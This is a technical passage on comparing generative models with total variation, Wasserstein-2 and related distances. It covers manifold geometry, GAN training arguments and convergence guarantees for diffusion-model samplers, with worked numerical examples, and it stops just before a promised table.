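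These tests used k = 1, but the scores depend heavily on k. For one image generator, precision was 0.52 with k = 1, 0.78 with k = 3 and 0.98 with k = 20. Precision and recall are comparable only between models tested with the same k, the same feature network and the same number of samples. Papers still rely on them; for example, *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) cites strong precision and recall with k = 3 as evidence that its images are realistic and diverse.

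Large balls can also hide visible damage. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the compressed codes of 5,000 photos and decoded them. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even when the photos were visibly degraded. However, the reference set included the originals, so each damaged photo had a close match there, which a generator's own mistakes usually wouldn't have.

Their alternative uses the distances themselves instead of balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated sample to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real sample to its nearest generated one. Each resembles a transport cost, except that many samples can share the same destination. With r = 10 and a few thousand samples per mode, the four faulty models would score as follows.

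| Model | TV | W2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drops 5 modes) | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| B (5% junk) | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| C (slight blur) | almost 1 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| D (wrong proportions) | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A perfect model would also score 0.14 on both, the usual distance between neighbours within a mode. The Chamfer scores therefore separate dropped modes from junk and barely penalise the slight blur, but unlike TV and W2, they don't detect Model D's wrong proportions at all. They also don't penalise a model for copying its training images, which *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for generated medical scans, measures separately.

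## How does each distance treat the geometry of the data space?

Under the manifold hypothesis, images and many other kinds of data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. A model can err by placing samples off this surface or by spreading them over it in the wrong proportions. TV and W2 penalise these two errors very differently, as an example with a circle shows.

### Two faulty models of a circle

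Suppose we compare two models of data that is uniform on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional space.

- The wide model is uniform on a circle of radius 1.01.
- The lopsided model stays exactly on the data's circle, but its density at angle θ is (1 + cos θ)/2π instead of 1/2π. It produces points near θ = 0 twice as often as it should and points near θ = 180° almost never.

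The wide model's TV is 1, because the event "exactly 1 from the centre" has probability 1 under the data and 0 under the model. Moving every point inwards by 0.01 turns the model's distribution into the data distribution. No transport plan can move the points less, because the two circles are 0.01 apart everywhere, so W2 is 0.01.

For the lopsided model, TV is half the integral of |cos θ|/(2π) around the circle. The average of |cos θ| is 2/π, so TV is 1/π ≈ 0.318.

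W2 is at least the distance between the two means. The data's mean is the centre of the circle, and the model's mean lies 0.5 to the right of it, because cos θ averages ½ under the model. The difference in spread raises this lower bound a little. The horizontal standard deviation is 0.71 for the data and 0.5 for the model, and adding the square of this 0.21 difference to the square of the distance between the means raises the bound to 0.54. Moving each of the model's points from angle θ to angle θ + sin θ turns the model into the data at a root-mean-square distance of 0.69, so W2 lies between 0.54 and 0.69.

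| Model | TV | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (uniform, radius 1.01) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Lopsided (radius 1) | 0.318 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

The wide model has the largest possible TV distance from the data, but its W2 distance is at least 54 times smaller than the lopsided model's. Its W2 distance would still be smaller if its radius were 1.5.

Which ranking is more useful depends on the application. If the points represent images and nobody can see a difference of 0.01, the wide model is nearly perfect. If the circle is a hard constraint, such as a conservation law that a simulation must obey exactly, every sample from the wide model violates it, while the lopsided model's samples all satisfy it.

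### Why TV gives so many models the same score

The wide model's TV would be 1 at any radius other than 1. Its W2 would be 0.01 at radius 1.01, 1 at radius 2 and 99 at radius 100.

The same thing happens on any surface S that has a lower dimension than the space around it. The data always fall on S, so any model that gives S probability zero has a TV of 1. This includes every model with an ordinary density, because S has no volume. For example, a model that spreads its samples evenly over the band between radius 0.99 and radius 1.01 has a W2 of about 0.006 but a TV of 1. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that the usual formula for KL is also invalid here, because the data have no ordinary density.

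A model whose samples all lie on a surface, as a GAN's can, usually still has a TV distance of 1 from the data. If that surface only crosses the data's surface, the points they share have probability zero under both distributions. TV falls below 1 only if the two surfaces coincide over some area.

Real data may not lie exactly on a surface, so suppose the circle has some thickness. Let the radius be normally distributed with standard deviation s around 1 in the data and around 1.01 in the wide model. The angle has the same distribution in both, so the TV between the data and the model is the TV between the two distributions of the radius.

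| Thickness s | TV | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999994 | 0.01 |

TV measures the error relative to the thickness of the data. A model has to match the surface to within about that thickness before its TV drops noticeably below 1.

### The Wasserstein GAN argument

This difference became the main argument for a new way of training GANs in *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). In the paper's example, the data are uniform on a vertical line segment of length 1, and the model is uniform on a copy shifted sideways by θ. For every θ other than 0, TV is 1 and KL is infinite. W1 is |θ|, and so is every other Wasserstein distance, including W2, because the optimal plan moves every point sideways by the same amount (*Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling*, 2017).

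The example matters for training because a network learns in small steps, each adjusting the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With W1 as the loss, that direction leads towards θ = 0 from any starting point. TV is flat everywhere except for a sudden drop at θ = 0, so there is no direction to follow. The original theory of GANs connects their training to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, which is also flat here.

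Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that if a generator's output changes continuously with its parameters, then so does W1, but that this is not true of KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They concluded that TV, KL and Jensen–Shannon are "not sensible cost functions" for data on low-dimensional surfaces.

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a "critic", a network that outputs a score instead of a probability. The critic learns to approximate the 1-Lipschitz function whose averages under the data and the model differ most, because that difference is W1. To limit the critic's slope, the method keeps each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which "Wasserstein GAN" calls "a clearly terrible way" to do it. On photos of bedrooms, the paper reported more stable training and a loss that fell as the pictures improved. Later versions penalise the critic's slope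 directly.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested the parallel-lines argument by training an ordinary GAN on the problem, and the GAN succeeded. They attribute this to the generator's loss. Let D be the probability the discriminator gives to a sample being real. In the theoretical version of a GAN, the generator minimises log(1 − D), which is almost flat when the discriminator is sure that the sample is fake. In practice, developers nearly always minimise −log D, which is steep there and which the original GAN paper had already recommended. The parallel-lines argument therefore applied to a version few people used.

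The ordinary GAN's fit got worse when Fedus and colleagues placed the line in a space with more dimensions, and a penalty on the discriminator's slope improved it. That penalty came from work on Wasserstein GANs, but it helped even though the ordinary GAN isn't based on W1. Fedus and colleagues argue that GAN training is a game between two networks and need not reduce any particular distance at each step.

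Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, questioned whether a critic estimates W1 at all. They also found that a variant that estimated W1 between small batches much more accurately produced blurry faces, while the usual variant produced realistic ones.

Small batches are part of the reason for the blur. On a collection of celebrity photos, a batch of real faces was on average closer in W1 to a batch of identical copies of the average face than to a second batch of real faces. A generator that always produced the average face would therefore have a lower loss than a perfect one. This fault disappears when W1 compares the full distributions. However, the blur persisted when Stanczuk and colleagues used a smoothed version of the distance that needs far fewer samples, so they also blamed the pixel-by-pixel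 ground metric.

More recent GANs have also done well without W1. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) describes a GAN that outperformed StyleGAN2 on four image collections, using slope penalties and a loss that scores real and generated samples relative to each other. The parallel-lines calculation still correctly describes the distances, but it explains much less about why some GANs train better than others.

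### Choosing a ground metric

W2 can rank models that miss the surface the data lie on because it uses a ground metric, but its value is only as meaningful as that metric. For images, the Euclidean distance between pixel values often doesn't match human judgements of similarity.

A 256 × 256 colour image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same when shifted sideways by one pixel, but every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Euclidean distance between the original and the shifted image is about 443, the largest possible, while a plain grey image is about 222 from the original. For this image, a model that draws the stripes one pixel out of place would therefore have twice the W2 of a model that draws plain grey.

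Less artificial examples have the same problem. Making a photo slightly brighter by adding 0.1 to every value moves it by 44. Painting over a person's face in a 32 × 32 patch, changing each value there by 0.5, moves it by only 28. Stanczuk and colleagues collected similar examples from ImageNet, in which a slightly altered photo was farther from the original than a photo of something else.

The choice of metric affects how W2 ranks imperfect models, but with any true metric, W2 is zero only for a perfect model. Feature vectors from a neural network reflect an image's content better than pixels do, but if the network gives two different images the same vector, the distance between them is zero, so W2 can be zero for an imperfect model.

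TV does not depend on the geometry of the data space, because no reversible encoding of the data changes it. The drawback is that it counts a one-pixel shift, a grey image and a picture of a different object as equally wrong.

### Text

Text has no obvious default metric. Suppose we insert one word at the start of a 1,000-token passage. If distance is the number of positions where the two passages have different tokens, the new passage is nearly 1,000 away from the original, because every later token has shifted by one position. If distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage into the other, it is 1 away. Neither distance reflects meaning. Adding "not" to "the treatment is safe" is a single insertion, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of the words. Distances between embedding vectors handle paraphrases better, but they depend on which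 network produces the vectors.

TV is the more natural choice for text, which is discrete, because it needs no metric. It also avoids the thin-surface problem, because a typical language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens. The model's support therefore includes all the data, and its TV from the data is always below 1. We can also calculate the TV between two models' next-token predictions exactly, as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities over the vocabulary.

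TV still counts a near miss as a full mismatch. If a model always writes "grey" where the data always have "gray", its TV is at least the share of data passages that contain "gray". TV also tends to grow with passage length, much as it does with batch size. A TV of 0.001 for each next token can become a TV of 0.63 over 1,000 tokens.

### Learning the surface before the density

A model can learn the surface the data lies on but get the distribution over that surface wrong. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and Cresswell, 2022) proves that this can happen under maximum-likelihood training and calls it manifold overfitting.

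The circle shows how it happens. Give a model a narrow band around the circle, with a normally distributed radius of standard deviation s and any density we like over the angles. The average log-density that the model gives to the data is

−log s + (average log-density over the angles) + a constant.

As s shrinks, the first term grows without limit, whatever the density over the angles is. The lopsided density lowers the log-likelihood by log 2 compared with the uniform one, but halving s raises it by log 2. A lopsided band of width s/2 therefore has the same likelihood as a correct band of width s. Both have a TV of 1, while W2 is about s for the correct band and at least about 0.5 for the lopsided one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues propose compressing the data to fewer dimensions, then fitting the likelihood there. They prove that this recovers the right distribution, given unlimited data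 and a flexible enough model.

Diffusion models have a related weakness. They learn the score (the gradient of the log-density) of data with added noise, at many noise levels. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, worked out what the log-density looks like when the noise level σ is small. At a point x near the surface, it is approximately

log p_σ(x) ≈ −(distance from x to the surface)²/(2σ²) + log p(nearest point on the surface) + terms that don't depend on p,

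where p is the density of the data on the surface. The distance to the surface enters at order 1/σ², and the density only at order 1.

Suppose the true density on the circle is the lopsided one and σ is 0.01. A typical noised point is about 0.01 from the circle, where the score has a component of size 100 pointing back towards the circle. At θ = 90°, the component along the circle, which carries the information about the density, has size 1. If σ falls to 0.001, the first component grows to 1,000 and the second stays at 1. If a network makes a 2% error in the larger component and some of that error spills into the smaller one, it can easily get the density wrong even though its estimated score still points almost straight at the circle.

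Li and colleagues turn this into error limits. They take the largest score error in a region around the surface and let σ tend to 0.

| Largest error in the score as σ → 0 | What the samples do |
|---|---|
| Grows more slowly than 1/σ² | Concentrate on the surface |
| Shrinks to 0 | Also recover the density on the surface |
| Stays bounded but doesn't shrink | Concentrate on the surface, possibly with a wrong density |

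A milder version of the lopsided model, with density (1 + ½ cos θ)/2π, illustrates the last row. Near the circle, its score differs from the uniform distribution's by at most about 0.6, however small σ is. But the TV between the two distributions is 0.159, and the W2 is at least 0.25.

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on points with a non-uniform density on an ellipse. At σ = 0.01, the density of its samples clearly differed from that of the data. They conclude that researchers should often aim to recover the surface instead of the density, and propose a sampler that multiplies the score by a power of σ to make its samples uniform on the surface. Unless the data are also uniform, this sampler has a nonzero TV and W2 even when it works perfectly.

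Their analysis has two main limits, which they acknowledge. It takes the error in the final distribution's score as given and doesn't track how errors build up during sampling. It also bounds the error at every point, while training only makes it small on average.

### Reaching the surface with a very inaccurate score

In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) removed the first of these limits by following the samples themselves. They assume that the error in the score is at most a fixed fraction of the true score at every point and noise level. For the standard sampler, they prove that every sample reaches the surface with probability 1, from any starting point, as long as that fraction is below 50%.

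The proof must show that the pull of the score outweighs the random noise the sampler keeps adding. Near the surface, the true score points toward the surface's nearest point, and its strength grows in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time left. An error of less than 50% can weaken or tilt this pull but not reverse it. Alieva and colleagues show that the distance to the surface then shrinks at least as fast as √(t |log t|), up to a constant. The constant grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, as the length of ordinary pixel noise does.

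Real samplers take a limited number of steps. If each step covers a fixed share of the remaining time, the distance to the surface shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as long as the relative error is below 100%. Progress is slowest near points with more than one nearest point on the surface, such as the centre of the circle, where the score changes direction abruptly.

The theorem assumes a smooth, closed surface and a density on it that is bounded above and never close to zero. It gives no guarantee about the density of the samples on the surface.

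The learned density can still be accurate, though. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, point out that a diffusion model also learns scores at higher noise levels, where the mixture proportions affect the score much more. For example, two clusters on a line might be centred at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. Changing their relative sizes changes the score only around the midpoint, and fewer than one sample in a million from either cluster falls beyond it. Adding noise with standard deviation 4.9 increases each cluster's standard deviation to 5, so 16% of its samples fall beyond the midpoint, and the score there depends strongly on the relative sizes.

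For mixtures of Gaussians, Dennehy and colleagues prove that the training loss over all noise levels controls the error in the proportions. They also find that the noise schedule, which sets how much of training and sampling happens at each noise level, can weaken this control and leave some modes too common. So a diffusion model's proportions depend largely on its accuracy at intermediate noise levels, where the 50% error that is harmless for reaching the surface can significantly distort them.

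### What distance to the surface adds

If a diffusion model's samples land exactly on the circle but follow the lopsided density, TV is 0.318. If the sampler stops slightly early, as most do, a little noise remains and TV is 1, the same as for a model that produces only noise.

W2 hardly changes in the second case. For a model on a circle of radius r, its square splits exactly into two parts:

W2² = (r − 1)² + r × (W2 after moving the samples straight onto the data's circle)².

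If the lopsided model has a radius of 1.01, the first part is 0.0001 and the second is at least 0.29. W2 therefore comes almost entirely from the wrong density, and moving the samples exactly onto the circle would barely decrease it.

A third number, the root-mean-square distance from the model's samples to the nearest point on the surface, separates the two errors. It never exceeds W2, because every transport plan moves each sample to some point on the surface.

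| Model | TV | W2 | Distance to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, radius 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lopsided, radius 1 | 0.318 | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0 |
| Lopsided, radius 1.01 | 1 | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Uniform, radius 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always the same point on the circle | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The lopsided model of radius 1.01 and the uniform model of radius 1.6 have the same TV and about the same W2, but only the lopsided model produces realistic samples. Nobody knows the surface that real images lie on, so researchers have to measure the distance to the nearest real sample instead, as Chamfer-Fidelity does.

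The last row shows that distance to the surface isn't enough either, because a model that has collapsed to one realistic image scores a perfect 0. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) therefore adds a coverage condition. A model covers the surface at scale δ if, for every point on the surface, the probability it gives to the region within δ of that point is at least some fixed fraction of the probability under the data.

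A training set of N examples on a k-dimensional surface covers it only down to a scale of about N^(−1/k), because smaller regions often contain no examples. Shen and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a fairly inaccurate score at low noise can cover the surface down to a scale of about N^(−β/(4k)), where β measures how smooth the surface is. With a million examples, k = 20 and β = 8, and ignoring constants, the scales are 0.5 for the training set and 0.25 for the model. The model fills gaps between the training examples with new points that lie close to the surface.

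Coverage is a much weaker guarantee than a small TV or W2. The milder lopsided model gives every part of the circle at least half the probability it should have, so it covers the circle at every scale. But its TV is 0.159 and its W2 is at least 0.25.

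## Which distance do convergence proofs for diffusion models use?

Most proofs that a diffusion model's output is close to its data use TV, because the error that training reduces is enough to bound TV. Proofs in W2 need extra conditions on the network or the data, and the constants in their bounds are often very large. The most general guarantees combine the two distances.

### How a diffusion model generates a sample

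Training starts by adding noise to real data. In a common version, the noising process shrinks a data point x₀ towards zero while adding Gaussian noise, so that after a time t it has become

x_t = e^(−t) x₀ + σ_t z, where σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t)

and z is standard Gaussian noise. At t = 1, each value has 37% of its original size and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93. At t = 10, almost nothing of the original is left. Write p_t for the density of x_t.

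To generate data, the model has to run this process backwards from a large time T. Tang and Zhao (2024), in *Score-based diffusion models via stochastic differential equations*, derive the reverse process, which depends on the data only through the score, ∇log p_t. A short reverse step of length h moves a point from y to

y + h (y + 2∇log p_t(y)) + √(2h) z,

with fresh noise z each time. If we start from a draw from p_T and make the steps ever shorter, the final point follows the data distribution P exactly.

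If the data were a single point x₀, the score at x would be (e^(−t) x₀ − x)/σ_t², a vector pointing from the noisy sample x towards the scaled-down data point e^(−t) x₀. For a whole dataset, the score is the average of these vectors over all data points, each weighted by the probability that x came from it. A network can learn this average by regression, predicting the noise z in a noisy sample, because the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is −σ_t times the score.

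Tang and Zhao show that this training loss equals the average squared error in the score plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. So training reduces the score error, but developers can't calculate that error from the loss because they don't know the constant.

A real sampler differs from the exact reverse process in three ways:

- It starts from pure Gaussian noise, because nobody can sample from p_T directly.
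- It uses the learned score s instead of the true one. Write η for the root-mean-square length of the difference, averaged over the noised data.
- It takes a finite number of steps and holds the score fixed during each one, which causes a discretisation error.

### Bounding TV by comparing whole paths

Tang and Zhao give a short proof of a total variation bound that Sitan Chen, Sinho Chewi and colleagues established in 2022. The proof handles the errors from the starting point and the score separately.

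For the starting point, imagine running the same sampler from p_T and from pure noise. By the data processing inequality, the TV between the two outputs is at most the TV between the two starting distributions. When T is large, the KL between Gaussians together with Pinsker's inequality limits this to about

½ e^(−T) √(E‖x₀‖²).

For images with a typical norm of 443, T = 10 makes this 0.01.

For the score, we compare the entire path of the exact process with the entire path of the process that uses the learned score. In one short step from the same point y, both processes draw their next position from a Gaussian with variance 2h in every direction. The centres of these Gaussians are 2h‖s(y) − ∇log p_t(y)‖ apart. By the earlier formula for Gaussians of equal variance, the KL between them is

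h ‖s(y) − ∇log p_t(y)‖².

The log-ratio of the two densities for a whole path is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps, so the KLs add up. In the limit of short steps, the KL between the two distributions of paths is

∫₀ᵀ E‖s − ∇log p_t‖² dt,

which is at most η²T if the root-mean-square error is at most η at all times. Girsanov's theorem gives the same formula directly in continuous time. Mathematicians call this a change of measure, because it expresses probabilities under one process in terms of the other.

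The generated sample is the last point of the path. Discarding the rest of the path can't increase the KL, so Pinsker's inequality gives

TV ≤ η √(T/2).

The average in the KL divergence is over the exact process, whose positions are distributed like noised data. Training reduces this same average, so the proof needs no other assumptions about the network.

The same calculation also bounds the discretisation error. During a step of length h, the noise moves the point by about √(2dh), where d is the number of dimensions. If the true score is L-Lipschitz, this movement changes the score by at most about L√(2dh). Integrating the square of that change over a run of length T gives a KL of about L²dhT, so the number of steps needed for a TV of ε grows as d/ε².

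These bounds are far from practical for images. With T = 10, guaranteeing a TV of 0.01 requires η below about 0.0045. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the score vector has a typical length of at least 443, so the network would have to be accurate to about one part in 100,000. With L = 1, the simple discretisation argument requires about a billion steps for a TV of 0.1, whereas real samplers take a few hundred or fewer. The true TV may be much smaller than the bound, because the bound includes every difference between the paths, even those that later steps undo.

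### Bounding W2 by running two samplers with the same noise

For W2, we need a coupling of the real and generated samples. The usual one runs the exact process and the approximate process side by side with the same random noise at every step. The noise then cancels when we subtract one position from the other. If the exact process is at u and the approximate one is at v, a step of length h changes the difference between them by

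h (u − v) + 2h (∇log p_t(u) − s(v)).

The root-mean-square distance between the two final points is an upper bound on W2. To bound this distance, we have to split the last bracket into a score error and a term that depends on how steep a score function is. There are two ways to do this.

| Split of ∇log p_t(u) − s(v) | Function that must not be steep | Where the score error is measured |
|---|---|---|
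| [∇log p_t(u) − ∇log p_t(v)] + [∇log p_t(v) − s(v)] | The true score | Where the approximate sampler goes |
| [∇log p_t(u) − s(u)] + [s(u) − s(v)] | The learned score | On noised data, as in training |

Tang and Zhao use the split in the upper row. Since they don't know which points the approximate sampler will visit, they assume that the score error is small at every point. In *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, Beyler and Bach (2025) argue for the split in the lower row, because training reduces the error on noised data. This split requires assuming that the learned score is Lipschitz, which the training loss doesn't enforce.

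If the relevant score has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between the two processes can grow at a rate of up to 1 + 2L, so an early error could grow by a factor of e^((1+2L)T). With L = 1 and T = 10, that factor is about 10¹³. The TV proof has no such factor because it adds up the errors without multiplying them.

The bound is much better if the data distribution is strongly log-concave. The true score then pulls any two points towards each other. Let κ measure the strength of this pull, with κ = 1 for a standard Gaussian. The distance between the processes changes at a rate of 1 − 2κ, which is negative when κ is above ½. For κ = 1,

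W2 ≤ e^(−T) × (W2 between the starting distributions) + 2η,

where η is now the largest score error at any point. Later steps keep shrinking earlier errors, so the score term doesn't grow with T, whereas the one in the TV bound grows as √T.

Separate clusters break this condition. Suppose the data form two equal clusters on a line, centred at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. After a noising time t, the centres are at ±5e^(−t) and the standard deviation is still 1. At the midpoint, the slope of the score is 25e^(−2t) − 1, so two nearby points there move apart at a rate of 50e^(−2t) − 1. This rate is positive during the last 1.96 units of the reverse process, when samples settle into one cluster or the other. Over that period, a small gap at the midpoint grows by a factor of about 6 billion. Few samples are near the midpoint late in the process, so the real error is much smaller, but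 a proof that uses the steepest slope at every moment has to include the full factor.

Beyler and Bach analyze the general case of data inside a ball of radius R, using a version of the process that adds noise of variance t without shrinking the data. Once t exceeds R², the noised density is strongly log-concave, and errors shrink. They point out that proofs assuming log-concave data cover only this easy part of the process. Below R², errors can grow, and the W2 bound for the random sampler contains the factor e^(R²/τ), where τ is the variance of the noise remaining at the end. For 256 × 256 colour images with values between 0 and 1, R² is about 49,000, so if the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is about e^(4.9 million).

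### A small average error can hide an explosion

A W2 bound needs some condition on the learned score, as an example from Beyler and Bach shows. Suppose the learned score is

s(x) = ∇log p_t(x) + α‖x‖x

for some tiny α. Its root-mean-square error on noised data is α√(E‖x‖⁴), which we can make as small as we like. But far from the data, the extra term dominates and pushes points outwards ever faster. Beyler and Bach prove that the sampler without random noise reaches infinity in a finite time with positive probability, and they conjecture that the random sampler can too.

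A simpler equation shows how rare this can be. If a point at position x moves outwards at speed 0.001x², it reaches infinity at time 1,000/x₀, where x₀ is its starting position. To get there by T = 10, it must start beyond 100, and a standard normal draw exceeds 100 with probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. So little mass has a negligible effect on TV, but it makes W2 infinite because it travels infinitely far.

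With a finite number of steps, the output stays finite, but its moments grow without limit as the steps get shorter. The TV and KL bounds still hold even though the process diverges, which Beyler and Bach see as a weakness of those measures. For images, developers can easily fix the problem by clipping every output to the permitted range of pixel values.

### Early stopping

As with the circle earlier, the score near a thin surface grows without limit as the noise disappears. Neither the network's approximation nor the sampler's finite steps stay accurate as it grows, so samplers usually stop while a little noise remains. They then target the slightly noised data distribution instead of P.

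Leaving noise of standard deviation σ in each of a sample's d values moves the sample by about σ√d, so it adds at most about that much to W2. For a 256 × 256 colour image with σ = 0.01, this is 4.4, or 1% of the typical norm.

The effect on TV depends on the data. If the data follow a standard Gaussian, the same noise produces a TV of at most 0.016. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the TV is 1 for any σ above zero, because the noise moves almost every sample off the surface.

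Lee, Lu and Tan (2022), in *Convergence of score-based generative modeling for general data distributions*, therefore call TV guarantees "unattainable" for data on such surfaces. The obstacle is the noise that remains when the sampler stops. Alieva and colleagues proved that some samplers do converge to the surface, but these run in continuous time until no noise is left.

### Three theorems for general data

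Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by using both distances. They assume that the data lie in a ball of radius R ≥ √d and that the score error is small on average over the noised data, with a larger error allowed at low noise levels, where the true score is larger. They prove that the output is within a TV of ε of some distribution P′, which is within a W2 of δ of the data. In the proof, P′ is the slightly noised data, so the TV bound covers the errors during sampling and the W2 bound covers early stopping.

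Two further theorems give bounds in one distance.

| Guarantee | Condition on the data | Score accuracy required, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| TV of ε from a distribution that is within W2 of δ of P | Bounded | ε^6.5 δ^5 / (R^9 d^2.25) |
| W2 of δ from P, after cutting off outliers | Bounded | δ^18 / (R^22 d^2.25) |
| TV of ε from P | Smooth density with light tails | ε^11.5 / (R^14 d^2.25 L^5) |

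For the pure W2 bound, Lee and colleagues replace with zero any output outside a ball containing the data. All outputs are then bounded, so the misplaced share ε adds at most a constant times R√ε to W2. To keep this below δ, ε has to be about (δ/R)². Substituting that into the top row of the table gives the exponents in the middle row.

The pure TV bound requires the gradient of the log-density to be Lipschitz with constant L. A little noise hardly changes such a density, so the noised data are close to the original data in TV as well.

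These theorems apply to data with any number of modes. Earlier results either required conditions that in effect limited the data to a single mode or had errors that grew exponentially with the size of the data region. Lee and colleagues note that the result may seem surprising, because ordinary Langevin sampling needs such conditions even when the score is exact. A Langevin sampler has to find every mode from a poor starting point, using only the score of the final distribution. A diffusion model has the scores at every noise level and starts very close to the right distribution, so it only has to stay accurate as it removes the noise.

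The required accuracy is polynomial in every parameter but still extreme. For 256 × 256 colour images with R = √d, a W2 of 1 would require a score error of about 10⁻⁷⁰, ignoring constants. If the noised log-densities also satisfy a uniform smoothness condition, a TV part of 0.1 requires a score error of about 10⁻²⁰ at best. These theorems show that separate modes don't make the problem exponentially hard, but they can't certify an actual image generator.

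### How to read the combined guarantee

Suppose the output distribution Q is within TV distance ε of P′, and P′ is within W2 distance δ of the data distribution P. We can join the optimal couplings for the two distances, as Peyré glues transport plans to prove the triangle inequality. This gives a generated sample y, an intermediate sample x′ and a real sample x. Then y equals x′ with probability at least 1 − ε, and the root-mean-square distance between x′ and x is at most δ.

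So with probability 1 − ε, a generated sample is a real sample that has moved slightly. In the remaining cases, it can be anything. By Markov's inequality, the distance between y and x exceeds r with probability at most

ε + δ²/r².

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 1, at least 98% of the generated samples are within 10 of the real samples paired with them.

The converse also holds. Suppose some coupling of y ~ Q and x ~ P puts y within r of x with probability at least 1 − ε. Define x′ to be y when the two are within r of each other, and x otherwise. The distribution of x′ is then within ε of Q in TV and within r of P in W2.

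The combined guarantee allows for both of the faults that make TV and W2 disagree. Suppose the data are 256 × 256 colour images made of independent Gaussian values, and a model adds 0.01 to every value and also produces one blank image in 10,000. Its TV from the data is about 0.97, and its W2 is about 6.3. The combined guarantee holds with ε = 0.0001, which covers the blank images, and δ = 4.4, which covers the 0.01 shift.

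It also limits the error in some averages. If a statistic is L-Lipschitz and ranges from a to b, its averages under Q and P differ by at most

(b − a)ε + Lδ.

Suppose people rate images from 1 to 5, and the rating changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 1, the average ratings of generated and real images differ by at most 0.14. The guarantee doesn't cover the averages of unbounded quantities (a limit it shares with TV) or the exact probability of an event (a limit it shares with W2).

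The Lévy–Prokhorov metric measures the same kind of closeness with a single number. It is the smallest r such that, for every event A,

P(A) ≤ Q(within r of A) + r.

Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that this is equivalent to a statement about couplings. The metric is the smallest r for which some coupling puts x and y more than r apart with probability at most r. Setting r = ε + δ^(2/3) in the Markov bound above shows that the combined guarantee implies

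Lévy–Prokhorov distance ≤ ε + δ^(2/3).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance is at most 0.02. Conversely, if the distance is r, the combined guarantee holds with ε and δ both equal to r or arbitrarily close to it. The metric is small exactly when two distributions are close in the sense of weak convergence.

A single metric that combines both errors counts a 1% chance of a completely wrong sample the same as a displacement of 0.01, so its value depends on the units of the data. Two separate numbers are easier to interpret, especially for images, where a displacement of 1 may be invisible.

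### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly focused on reducing the number of steps, since each step runs the network at least once. The table lists the number of steps needed to reach an accuracy of ε in the stated distance, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Condition on the data | Distance | Steps for accuracy ε | Where the score error is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
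| Liang and colleagues | Bounded, with intrinsic dimension k | TV from slightly noised data | k/ε | Noised data |
| Beyler and Bach | Bounded, plus some Gaussian noise | W2 | Error proportional to √(dh) for steps of length h | Noised data, with a regular network |
| Stéphanovitch | Weakly log-concave, allowing a rough density | W2 | √d/ε | Noised data, with a regular network |
| Gentiloni Silveri and colleagues | Finite eighth moments | W2 with a cap on distance | d³/ε² | Exact process |
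| Gentiloni Silveri and colleagues | Weakly log-concave, with a smooth density | W2 | d³/ε² | The sampler's own path |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weakly log-concave | W2 | √d/ε, or √d/ε^(2/3) with a better sampler | The sampler's own path |

A weakly log-concave density falls off like a log-concave one between distant points, but it can have several peaks closer together. One example is a mixture of Gaussians with equal variances. The exact definition varies from paper to paper.

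The last row comes from Zhang, Pang and Wang, *Enhanced convergence guarantees of score-based generative models in W2-distance beyond log-concavity* (October 2026). Under weak log-concavity, they reduce the bound for the standard random sampler from d/ε² steps to √d/ε by treating the discretisation errors as partly random.

During a step of length h, the score changes in proportion to √(dh), so the position error from that step is proportional to √d × h^1.5. If the errors from all T/h steps pointed the same way, they would add up to about √(dh) for a fixed T. But most of the change comes from the fresh noise in that step, so its average is zero given everything before it. The errors partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, which gives about √d × h. Beyler and Bach had used the same cancellation for an exact score.

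Zhang and colleagues get the ε^(2/3) rate with the Poisson midpoint method. This sampler divides each step into many small ones but re-evaluates the score at only a few of them, chosen at random, so it runs the network about twice per full step on average. The random choice makes the correction right on average, but the score must also change smoothly over time.

The table below applies these rates to a 256 × 256 colour image with a typical norm of 443.

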